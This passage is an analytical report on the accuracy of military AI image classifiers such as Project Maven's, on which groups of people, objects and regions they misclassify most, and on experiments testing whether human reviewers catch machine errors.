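The public accuracy figures for Maven's image models come from officials and journalists, who seldom give details of the tests. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) covered the first trials. Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* covers the following years, and some of its findings appear in a review by Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, and Manson's interview with The Wire China. The only published comparison with human analysts comes from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Air Force Times cited in March 2026.

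| Place or date | Published figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle East, December 2017** | About 60% of objects identified correctly, rising to about 80% | Government Executive |
| **Somalia, first deployments** | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| **Philippines** | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| **Ukraine, early in the war** | 10% to 30%, then higher after retraining | The Wire China |
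| **Pentagon data published in 2024** | About 60% overall and below 30% in poor conditions, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times |

The improvement in 2017 took about eight days, during which Maven's team updated the software six times. The team had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the trial site had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that were missing from some of the training videos. This is good evidence that local retraining helps, but weaker evidence that the models would have scored 80 per cent elsewhere, because the team tested them at the same site it was adjusting them for.

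The figure for Somalia measures precision, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 80 per cent. A model could identify most of the objects in view and still draw more false boxes than true ones. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the model used in Somalia also processed each frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off as it detected and lost the same object. The operators soon stopped using it. They later resumed with help from a Maven contractor, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen. An imprecise detector can be useful when analysts have time to check each box and a missed person could kill soldiers.

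In Ukraine, the models couldn't at first recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the models. Manson reports that the scores recovered but gives no final figure. The retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

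The 24-point gap between Maven and human analysts is hard to interpret because Air Force Times does not describe the test. A fair comparison would give both the same images, time and answer key. Maven's team struggled to measure accuracy in the early years, partly because it had no human baseline, according to Manson. The analysts' score means they misidentified about one object in six. A model can also search far more ground than any analyst, so it may find real targets that people would never have looked at.

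The service members who first labelled Maven's images were inconsistent, and some scrawled expletives on the pictures. Careless labels make a model worse when they are in its training data and make its score unreliable when they are in the test data.

All these figures are old, and the companies have retrained or replaced the models since. They don't show that Maven is inaccurate now, and no public figure shows how accurate it was in the 2026 war with Iran. In the newest account, which concerns ships, Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels in 2023 and that by summer 2025 its models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship, and Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

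People involved in the work told Manson that the armed forces would accept more errors at sea than in a city. The argument has some force if civilian ships have actually left the area, because most of the remaining vessels are then military and a vessel is less likely to be wrongly flagged as a target.

Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. The article cites the Pentagon's 60 per cent figure as support, but the two figures probably measure different things. Matviyuk was describing recall, the share of actual targets that a system detects. A system can miss most camouflaged vehicles and still be right about nearly everything it flags. Aero Center still has an operator make the final decision to strike, to avoid hitting civilians.

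### A missile from above and Marines in a box

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force target recognition program that failed when its sensor data changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When engineers gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while its confidence stayed at about 90 per cent.

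The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell from the published account which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data, which are hard to improve. Armed forces may have many images from one viewpoint and very few from another, and they can't photograph an enemy's missiles from every side as easily as a car maker can film pedestrians. The high confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy, because selective deferral might have sent few of these mistakes to reviewers.

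In another test, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) trained a system to detect people and challenged US Marines to reach it undetected. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the account that Phil Root gave Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA (2019) identifies Root as manager of Squad X, its programme on AI for infantry squads. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight Marines who tried, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

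Even this small test rules out good performance against such tricks. Treating the eight attempts as independent gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 31 per cent on the probability of detection, though they were not fully independent because some Marines worked in pairs. Engineers could add pictures of moving boxes to the training data, but the next group of Marines would try something else. A fixed test set doesn't include opponents who adapt, so accuracy measured on it is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform once the enemy has studied it.

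### Why the scores differ

Scores vary partly because tests differ in the number of possible answers. Random guessing among 18 vehicle types is right 5.6 per cent of the time, so a model that scores 55.6 per cent is doing far better than chance. On a question with two equally common answers, such as whether a vehicle is military or civilian, the same score would be little better than tossing a coin. Scores from tests with different categories shouldn't be ranked against each other.

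Comparisons that keep the same model and change the conditions are more informative. The TNO model's score dropped to 45 per cent on one video, and Maven's models performed much worse in the green landscape of the Philippines than in the desert. The Air Force program failed after a change of sensor and viewpoint. Each model had performed well on other images, and its score depended heavily on how closely the new images resembled those. A force that plans to use a classifier in a new country therefore needs to test it there, or at least on images from similar terrain.

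### What exercises can measure

Test sets are good for comparing models because every model is tested on the same images. Exercises can also show how soldiers use the labels, whether approvals reach the firing unit and what happens in bad weather. The XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the series through interviews and a visit. Each exercise started with simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises.

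During this work, soldiers noticed that a model performed worse as the weather changed, and they got the developers to improve it. A test on stored images would have caught the problem only if it had included images taken in that weather. Soldiers can also report failures that a confusion matrix doesn't record, such as flickering boxes or a label that hides what a person is carrying.

Exercise organisers know what they have placed on the range, so they could count errors precisely. They could add decoys, ambulances and lorries loaded with pipe, then record how many the software flags as targets and how many its users approve. Probasco reports no such count. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by targeting efficiency. Exercises also produce few independent cases, and a firing range lacks the traffic of a town.

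### Why speed figures are not accuracy figures

Most published results from Maven also describe efficiency. Probasco gives no error rate for the corps's 20-person targeting cell or for the far larger one it matched. The army's goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour also lacks a measure of quality. In Ukraine, the corps forwarded 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to Kraus. Those numbers show that the system could find, locate and send many targets, but not how many were labelled correctly.

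A system that flags targets faster at the same accuracy makes more mistakes per day. If 80 per cent of flags are correct, reviewers have to find 10 false ones at 50 flags a day and 200 at 1,000 a day. The same number of reviewers would then have a twentieth of the time for each flag.

Some of the speed may also come from removing checks. When Manson reported on the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, its developers had identified six points at which people took part in a targeting decision, and software was replacing them at three. One officer described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If an army measured accuracy by the share of labels accepted, a reviewer who accepted everything would produce an excellent score even if some labels were wrong.

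In DASH-2, an American exercise in battle planning rather than target classification, software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write 3, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of its plans would have worked. If staff needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as staff took to write their own three. To make a speed figure useful for judging a targeting system, testers would have to count correct decisions per hour and also report the number of civilian objects approved as targets.

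## Which people, objects and places are misclassified most

Armed forces rarely publish a classifier's errors by category. The closest public evidence comes from similar civilian software, mainly pedestrian detectors for driverless cars and models that label buildings in satellite images.

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes two ways misclassification can harm civilians. Software may label a civilian or a civilian object as a lawful target, or it may fail to detect a civilian. If a detector misses a child, staff expect fewer casualties from a strike nearby. The report relies on hypothetical cases that 15 experts discussed at a workshop, so it explains how these errors could arise but does not measure them.

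### Children, women at night and skin tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Annotators marked people as male or female and as children or adults. The skin tone labels came with the one American collection. The table shows the average share of people the detectors missed. These rates are best compared within pairs, such as children and adults, because the annotators could not label every person for every trait.

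| | All images | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| **Children** | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| **Men** | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| **Women** | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| **Light skin** | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| **Dark skin** | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, which agrees with an earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019). A gap in misses between men and women appeared only at night. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a review in which 44 per cent of 133 AI systems from various sectors showed gender bias, but that share doesn't measure how large their errors were.

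The result for skin tone is less clear. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2019 that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians, but they tested only two detectors on one data set. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, and three of their eight detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often. A force can't assume that a bias found in one detector will appear in another, or that it will disadvantage the same group.

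The best detectors' errors were the most concentrated on children. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 per cent of adults but 26.1 per cent of children, five times the rate. PRNet, the weakest detector, missed 44.7 per cent of adults and 61.3 per cent of children. Children made up 3 per cent of the labelled people, about 4 per cent of those PRNet missed and 13 per cent of those Faster R-CNN missed. Faster R-CNN is still safer for children than PRNet, but a buyer who reviewed its output less because of its low overall miss rate would be removing checks from a system whose remaining errors fall more heavily on children.

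Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children appear small in the image. The adults the detectors missed also tended to appear small. Size probably matters for drones too, since a child looks smaller than an adult from any height. But the percentages don't apply to drones, because the street cameras filmed from near eye level and the test counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view. A drone may film everyone from above and at a smaller size.

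### Wheelchairs and hidden legs

Few image collections include people with mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with more than 17,000 images, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals, and another with 5,819 images. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. Their nine categories separate a person in a wheelchair from someone pushing an empty one. They also compared seven detectors on the images, which helps a buyer choose one for these categories.

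A related test suggests why detectors may miss people who use such aids. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured how often pedestrian detectors miss people when part of the body is hidden. Hiding joints in the legs or hips raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. Someone in a wheelchair or crouching behind a wall shows less of the outline these detectors seem to rely on, although the test didn't include either case.

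According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. A detector trained on pre-war images may therefore miss a growing part of the population as the war goes on.

### Satellite images by region

The best-known regional breakdown uses FMoW, a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests of how well models perform under new conditions, includes a version of FMoW in which a model assigns each image to one of 62 building or land-use categories. The researchers trained the model on 76,863 images taken before 2013, then tested it on images from new locations, some from the same years and some from 2016 onwards.

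| Region | Accuracy on images from before 2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Africa** | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| **Asia** | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| **Europe** | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| **Americas** | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| **Oceania** | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| **All images** | 59.7% | 53.0% |

On the newer images, average accuracy fell by less than 7 points, but accuracy in Africa fell by almost 37. Results on the older images would not have predicted this, because Africa was one of the two best regions. The drop may be partly because the African images showed many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from other regions. The researchers also suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period. A military that tests a site classifier on archive images could see a similar unexpected drop in accuracy when it uses the classifier on current images.

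Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), a method for adapting a model to new conditions from a few images, reached 46.5 per cent in the worst region and 59 per cent overall. A competing method did better in the worst region but worse overall, so the choice depends on which figure the buyer values more.

Large models trained on huge collections of satellite images also seem less dependent on location than models built for one task, according to *GeoBS* (2025). But one large model in that study, CROMA, had a much stronger geographic bias than another, SatMAE, even though it was more accurate in almost every test. *FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) grouped images by climate and vegetation instead of continent. A model for mapping crops in South Africa scored 27.3 per cent overall on a measure of overlap with the true map, but 18.5 per cent in dry regions.

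### Civilian and military versions of the same vehicle

Armies and civilians often drive the same models of lorry, van and pickup. In the MSTAR radar tests, an older method mistook some lorries and bulldozers for armoured vehicles, but the tests can't show whether a classifier would distinguish a ZIL-131 lorry carrying shells from one carrying flour, because MSTAR contains only one ZIL-131.

When two vehicles produce the same sensor image, the classifier can only choose the label that was more common in training. If 900 of 1,000 identical lorries in the training data were military, labelling every such lorry military would be right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every civilian one. Better training on the same images can't fix this, because nothing in them distinguishes military lorries from civilian ones. The same problem may arise with an ambulance and an army van of the same model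 when a radar or heat sensor doesn't pick up their paint.

A useful test would be to film pairs of vehicles of the same model, one in military use and one in civilian use, from the same height and angle, and report how often the classifier labels the civilian vehicle military. Testers could also remove the markings from some vehicles to see whether the classifier relies on them.

### Why errors fall on particular groups

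The simplest cause of misclassification is a shortage of training examples. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, so a category with 1 per cent of the examples has little influence on the result. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a UNIDIR study, describes the effect in ImageNet, where more than half the pictures came from the United States and Britain and less than 3 per cent from China and India. Software trained on it labelled a white woman in a wedding dress as a bride but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art. Scarcity doesn't explain every difference, however, since Oceania also had few images in FMoW and the model did better there than anywhere else.

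Labels can also contain assumptions about who counts as a target. SIPRI (2024) gives the example of treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. Chandler explains that a classifier trained on records from Afghanistan, where forces had used sex and age to help decide whom they could attack, would learn as a general rule that men of military age are targets. If testers took the correct answers from the same records, the classifier would score well by repeating the assumption. Deleting sex and age from the data might not help, because clothing or weapons can act as proxies for them.

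New York's stop-and-frisk records show how hard such data are to repair. Police stopped people on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the Black people they stopped were a fifth as likely as the white people to have one. In *WILDS*, models trained to predict who had a weapon did worst on Black and Hispanic people, who made up more than 90 per cent of the stops. Training separate models on those groups didn't reduce the gap. The paper suggests that biased policing may have made the records for these groups less reliable, a problem that collecting more records in the same way would not solve.

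In other cases the label is sound, but civilians share the feature that the software uses. Bruun and Bo give as examples prepaid phones, which migrant workers may use as much as fighters do, and rifles carried for hunting or at celebrations. Suppose a district has 100 fighters, 80 of them with prepaid phones, and 2,000 migrant workers, half of them with prepaid phones. If other residents rarely use such phones, a rule based on them would flag 80 fighters, 1,000 migrant workers and hardly anyone else, so most of the errors would fall on one community.

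Finally, a model can assign only the labels it was built to use. The experts at SIPRI's workshop discussed a hypothetical drone munition programmed to hold fire when a person raised both arms. Someone who surrendered in another way would remain a target, because the designers had included only that one sign. Footage of people surrendering is rare, so the training data may contain too few examples to correct the omission.

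### Reporting categories and searching for weak ones

The easiest remedy is to report results for each category, though someone has to label the pictures by category first. Li and colleagues needed two annotators for each picture and a third person to settle disagreements. Developers can use the category results to correct the system. Chandler gives an example from the original paper on model cards, in which a smile detector wrongly detected smiles on older men more often than on other groups. Its developers could retrain it with more pictures of older men.

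Publishing the results within a force also affects who is responsible. SIPRI argues that relying on an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors may break the law of armed conflict, and that a failure to take precautions doesn't have to be intentional. A commander who has seen that a detector misses a quarter of children would struggle to argue that later misses were unforeseeable.

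Automatic searches look for poorly classified groups that nobody has defined in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) tried one on the satellite image dataset FMoW, using images from the same period as the training data to warn of poor performance in later years. This is useful because a force rarely has labelled images from a future war. But such a search can only find weaknesses that leave some trace in the older images, and when those images were grouped by region, the model appeared to do well on Africa.

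### More data, and training for the weakest group

New local images made the largest measured difference on FMoW. When the *WILDS* researchers replaced half of the training set with images from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent and the average rose from 53 to 57.4. Accuracy on the older images fell by only 0.7 points. In a separate test that involved counting wheat heads in photographs from new countries, adding local images raised accuracy from 49.6 to 63.3 per cent. The gain ranged from about 1 point at a site in Canada to 31 at one in Arizona. Two Arizona sets stayed below 50 per cent, partly because leaves hid the wheat, a problem that extra training data can't fix.

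Making a data set representative of a local population intrudes on people's privacy because, as SIPRI notes, someone has to watch that population. Buyers may also be unable to check whether the data are representative, because companies often keep their training data secret. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data.

Engineers can instead use Group DRO, a training method that repeatedly gives extra weight to the group with the largest training error. Hossain and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on satellite images. One adjusts the weights according to each group's results on validation data, and the other removes features associated with climate and vegetation from the model's internal description of an image. The table gives some of their results and the FMoW result from *WILDS*. The scores are accuracy for FMoW and F1 for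 the rest.

| Model and test | Remedy | Weakest group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FMoW baseline** | Group DRO | 32.3 → 30.8 | 53.0 → 52.1 |
| **SatMAE, land cover** | Group DRO | 74.5 → 89.7 | 93.9 → 91.3 |
| **DOFA, land cover** | Adjusted weights | 79.9 → 88.3 | 89.6 → 91.0 |
| **DOFA, land cover** | Removed features | 79.9 → 76.8 | 89.6 → 84.5 |
| **DOFA, several labels per image** | Group DRO | 37.9 → 38.7 | 47.7 → 43.0 |

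In the last row, the weakest group gained less than a point while the overall score fell by almost five. Adjusting the weights improved both scores for the same model on a different task, so helping the weakest group doesn't always lower average performance. No remedy was best in every case. A plausible explanation for the FMoW failure is that the researchers had defined the groups by year, so the method wasn't set up to improve results for Africa. A military would have to specify the groups it wants to protect before training, then test whether the remedy worked for its own model.

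### Separate thresholds, "unknown" and protected categories

A force can also change how it uses the model's scores. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 vehicles scored 0.9, and 894 of the 960 open-bed vehicles were military but only 6 of the 40 box-shaped vans were. Requiring a score above 0.9 for vans would remove 34 false flags and lose 6 real targets. Requiring it for every vehicle would remove all 1,000 flags, 900 of them correct. The separate threshold for vans loses far fewer real targets, at least until the enemy notices and starts moving launchers in vans.

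Reports of accuracy by category should use the threshold that the force will apply. *WILDS* avoids one common measure, the AUC, when comparing groups in a test on online comments, because the AUC assumes that users can set a separate threshold for each group. A detector might score most children above the background and still miss them at a threshold chosen for adults.

Another option is to let the software answer "unknown" when its score is low. *WILDS* cites a 2021 finding by Jones and colleagues that this can make accuracy on minority groups even worse. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 100 ambulances correctly and 60 as military. If "unknown" replaces 25 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones, only 15 of the remaining 65 labels are right, and accuracy on them falls from 40 to 23 per cent. The number of ambulances labelled military falls from 60 to 50, which is an improvement,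 but those 50 have high scores, so reviewers may check them less carefully. The software will also label some launchers "unknown", which lowers recall unless a person looks at them.

Some categories could always go to a human reviewer, whatever the classifier's score, but it is hard to decide what should trigger the review. In the invented town from earlier, the classifier labelled 200 of 500 ambulances correctly and flagged the other 300 as military. A rule that sends every vehicle labelled "ambulance" to a reviewer would miss all 300 ambulances in danger, because the classifier didn't label them as ambulances. The rule would have to use something else, such as a box-shaped body or a hospital nearby.

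Suppose body shape picks out all 300 flagged ambulances, plus 200 civilian trucks and 20 military vehicles. Reviewers would then give full attention to 520 of the 2,135 flags, about a quarter. If they wrongly rejected 2 of the 20 military vehicles, recall would fall by 0.4 points. This is a small loss if the reviewers can tell an ambulance from an army van in the images they have.

Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured setting limits in advance for autonomous weapons, which attack without such a review. They would keep these weapons out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature.

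### When groups become too small to measure

Critics of detailed breakdowns point out that each split leaves fewer cases. Hossain and colleagues had only 25 test images for one group in their land-cover test and 14 for another. SatMAE scored lowest on the group of 25, at 74.5, until Group DRO raised that score to 94.9 and other groups became the weakest. The researchers trained each model three times but tested it on the same 25 images each time, so the repeats don't show how it would do on other images. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) warns that a single error can dominate the score for the worst location when that location has only a few examples. Splitting also produces false alarms. If testers compare 100 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five will look different by chance even if the classifier treats them all alike.

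Even a small sample can reveal a large difference in error rates. The percentages in Li and colleagues' night-time results imply that the sample included only 71 children, of whom the detector YOLOX missed 39. If those cases are independent, a 95 per cent interval for its miss rate for children runs from about 43 to 66 per cent, far above the 18 per cent for adults. When a small group has a high error rate, testers can check whether it is due to chance by collecting new images of that group, which they would have to do anyway before retraining the model.

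Merging small groups can also help, though it can hide differences between them. *WILDS* combined several small groups in its comment test so that each had at least 500 examples of both kinds of comment, and tripled the size of the test set. It still had to leave out comments about mental illness because there were too few. Hossain and colleagues merged 14 types of climate and vegetation into six but kept the original labels, so others can split the results again when they have more images.

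The right size for a group also depends on what varies within it. *OT on the Map* (2026) groups FMoW images by country rather than continent, on the grounds that continents are too varied to be useful groups, but it includes only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. A military report that did the same would omit the places with the fewest training images. The report should list those places as untested, so that a commander operating there doesn't rely on the average for everywhere else.

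## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Knowing that a classifier often mislabels ambulances helps only if human reviewers catch those mistakes. Reviewers can accept a wrong label because of automation bias, or reject a correct one, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both errors, at rates that vary widely with the task and the participants.

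### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment, a survey game described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants judged by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

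Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so the rate was probably higher when it disagreed. They had good reason to want help, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

People who knew a little about AI followed it most. Those with the least knowledge, experience and familiarity had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after an algorithm's advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners in other subjects. But their measure counts switches after good and bad advice equally, so it shows how much the advice influenced people, not how many errors they caught.

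Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring errors. They ran the same game with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, they estimate that cadets followed the algorithm's advice 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The paper also reports these mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, right or wrong, which gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

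Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets played in 2025 and the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for skill.

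Kahn and colleagues report that cadets made the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. A participant who was right, saw the algorithm agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected its advice. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, which is close to the expected total of all easier rounds with advice from an algorithm. An algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine versions of a round, so 702 people playing five easier rounds each would have received it about 1,560 times.

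The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and trained (8.5 per cent of rounds) as when it described the adviser as still in training (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong in the game, so the cadets were responding only to the description. Reviewers who hear that a model is 95 per cent accurate may likewise trust it more on every vehicle, including the ambulances it usually misclassifies.

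### Random advice about a drone strike

Participants deferred far more in a simulation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, which disagreed with theirs at random half the time. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

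| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Kept their answer when it agreed** | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Accuracy after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. People reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, and 67.9 per cent when a humanoid robot disagreed using speech and gestures.

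Deferring was more reasonable than the results suggest, because participants had only a fading memory to go on, couldn't look again and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Those who deferred had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. An analyst who can pause and replay the footage has much better evidence, but one who has no time to open it may be in a similar position.

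### Soldiers and officer cadets

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public with nothing at stake. The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests the opposite result. It rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

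Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

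Approval rates show which source people trusted more, but not whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A reviewer who distrusts all software will reject some right targets as well as some wrong ones. Surveys also can't easily reproduce the pressure of a campaign. In Gaza, according to press reports, some reviews took about 20 seconds.

In a 2024 Australian experiment, 81 officer cadets acted as remote gunners (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger with a weapon, a camera or a phone appeared near friendly troops. The cadets clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant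 difference to how often cadets chose correctly.

The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the software. Ignoring it would have protected them from its errors but also deprived them of help they needed. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published estimates imply that cadets chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the labels. In a longer report on the same project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which users trust their own eyes.

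Interviews and written comments are weaker evidence because people don't always notice what has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. The study also concerned moral advice, which differs from classifying an object as a truck.

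Differences in what participants could see probably explain much of the variation in these experiments' results. Participants deferred most when they had to rely on memory and least when they were watching the evidence. If the same holds for targeting, reviewers will defer more on blurred images than on clear ones, because a blurred image leaves them with little besides the label to go on.

### Reliable machines and rare errors

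High accuracy can make reviewers less careful. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera reviewed earlier experiments and found, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The bias appeared even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. An analyst identifying a flagged vehicle has a similar task. However, few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people working unaided.

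*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that both experts and novices become complacent. It also describes an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still detected fewer than people doing the task by hand. Having a person check a machine therefore doesn't give the same protection as having that person look at the image from scratch.

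In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the system made only two mistakes. It missed a target, which 34 per cent of participants noticed, and raised a false alarm, which 67 per cent noticed. Participants who overlooked a failure came to trust the system more. In targeting, this effect could reinforce itself, because a reviewer who approves a wrong label and never learns of the mistake will count it as another success for the software.

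Reviewers' attention slips partly because they rarely find mistakes. In the invented test set from earlier, 195 of the classifier's 8,925 flags were wrong, so a reviewer who checked the footage for every flag would find no mistake about 45 times in 46. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper on pilots, people also can't sustain efficient attention for hours even when they try.

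Rarity also makes people searching images for tumours, weapons and other targets more inclined to answer "no", so they miss more of the targets that do appear. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites several psychological studies of this effect, including one in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones on average, although the researchers had told them the proportion beforehand. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

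In the 10 per cent condition, the miss rate rose as the researchers increased the panel from one person to seven. Majority voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so if each person independently recognises 48.9 per cent of the cancerous cells, a majority vote of three recognises only 48.4 per cent.

Reviewers are looking for wrong flags, and how rare those are depends on the classifier's precision. Wrong flags made up 2 per cent of all flags in the invented test but 77 per cent in the invented town. Reviewers in the town who realised this might overcorrect and reject flags on real military vehicles. Those who had heard only that the classifier was 95 per cent accurate might keep expecting few errors, at least until somebody told them how their decisions had turned out.

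A more accurate classifier can let fewer errors through even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so these findings are not a reason to prefer a worse one. Suppose one model gets 800 of 1,000 flags right and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the 200 wrong ones, so 40 get through. A better model gets 950 right, but its reviewers relax and catch only half of the 50 wrong ones, so 25 get through. The better model is safer as long as its reviewers catch more than 20 per cent of its errors.

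### How many wrong flags get through

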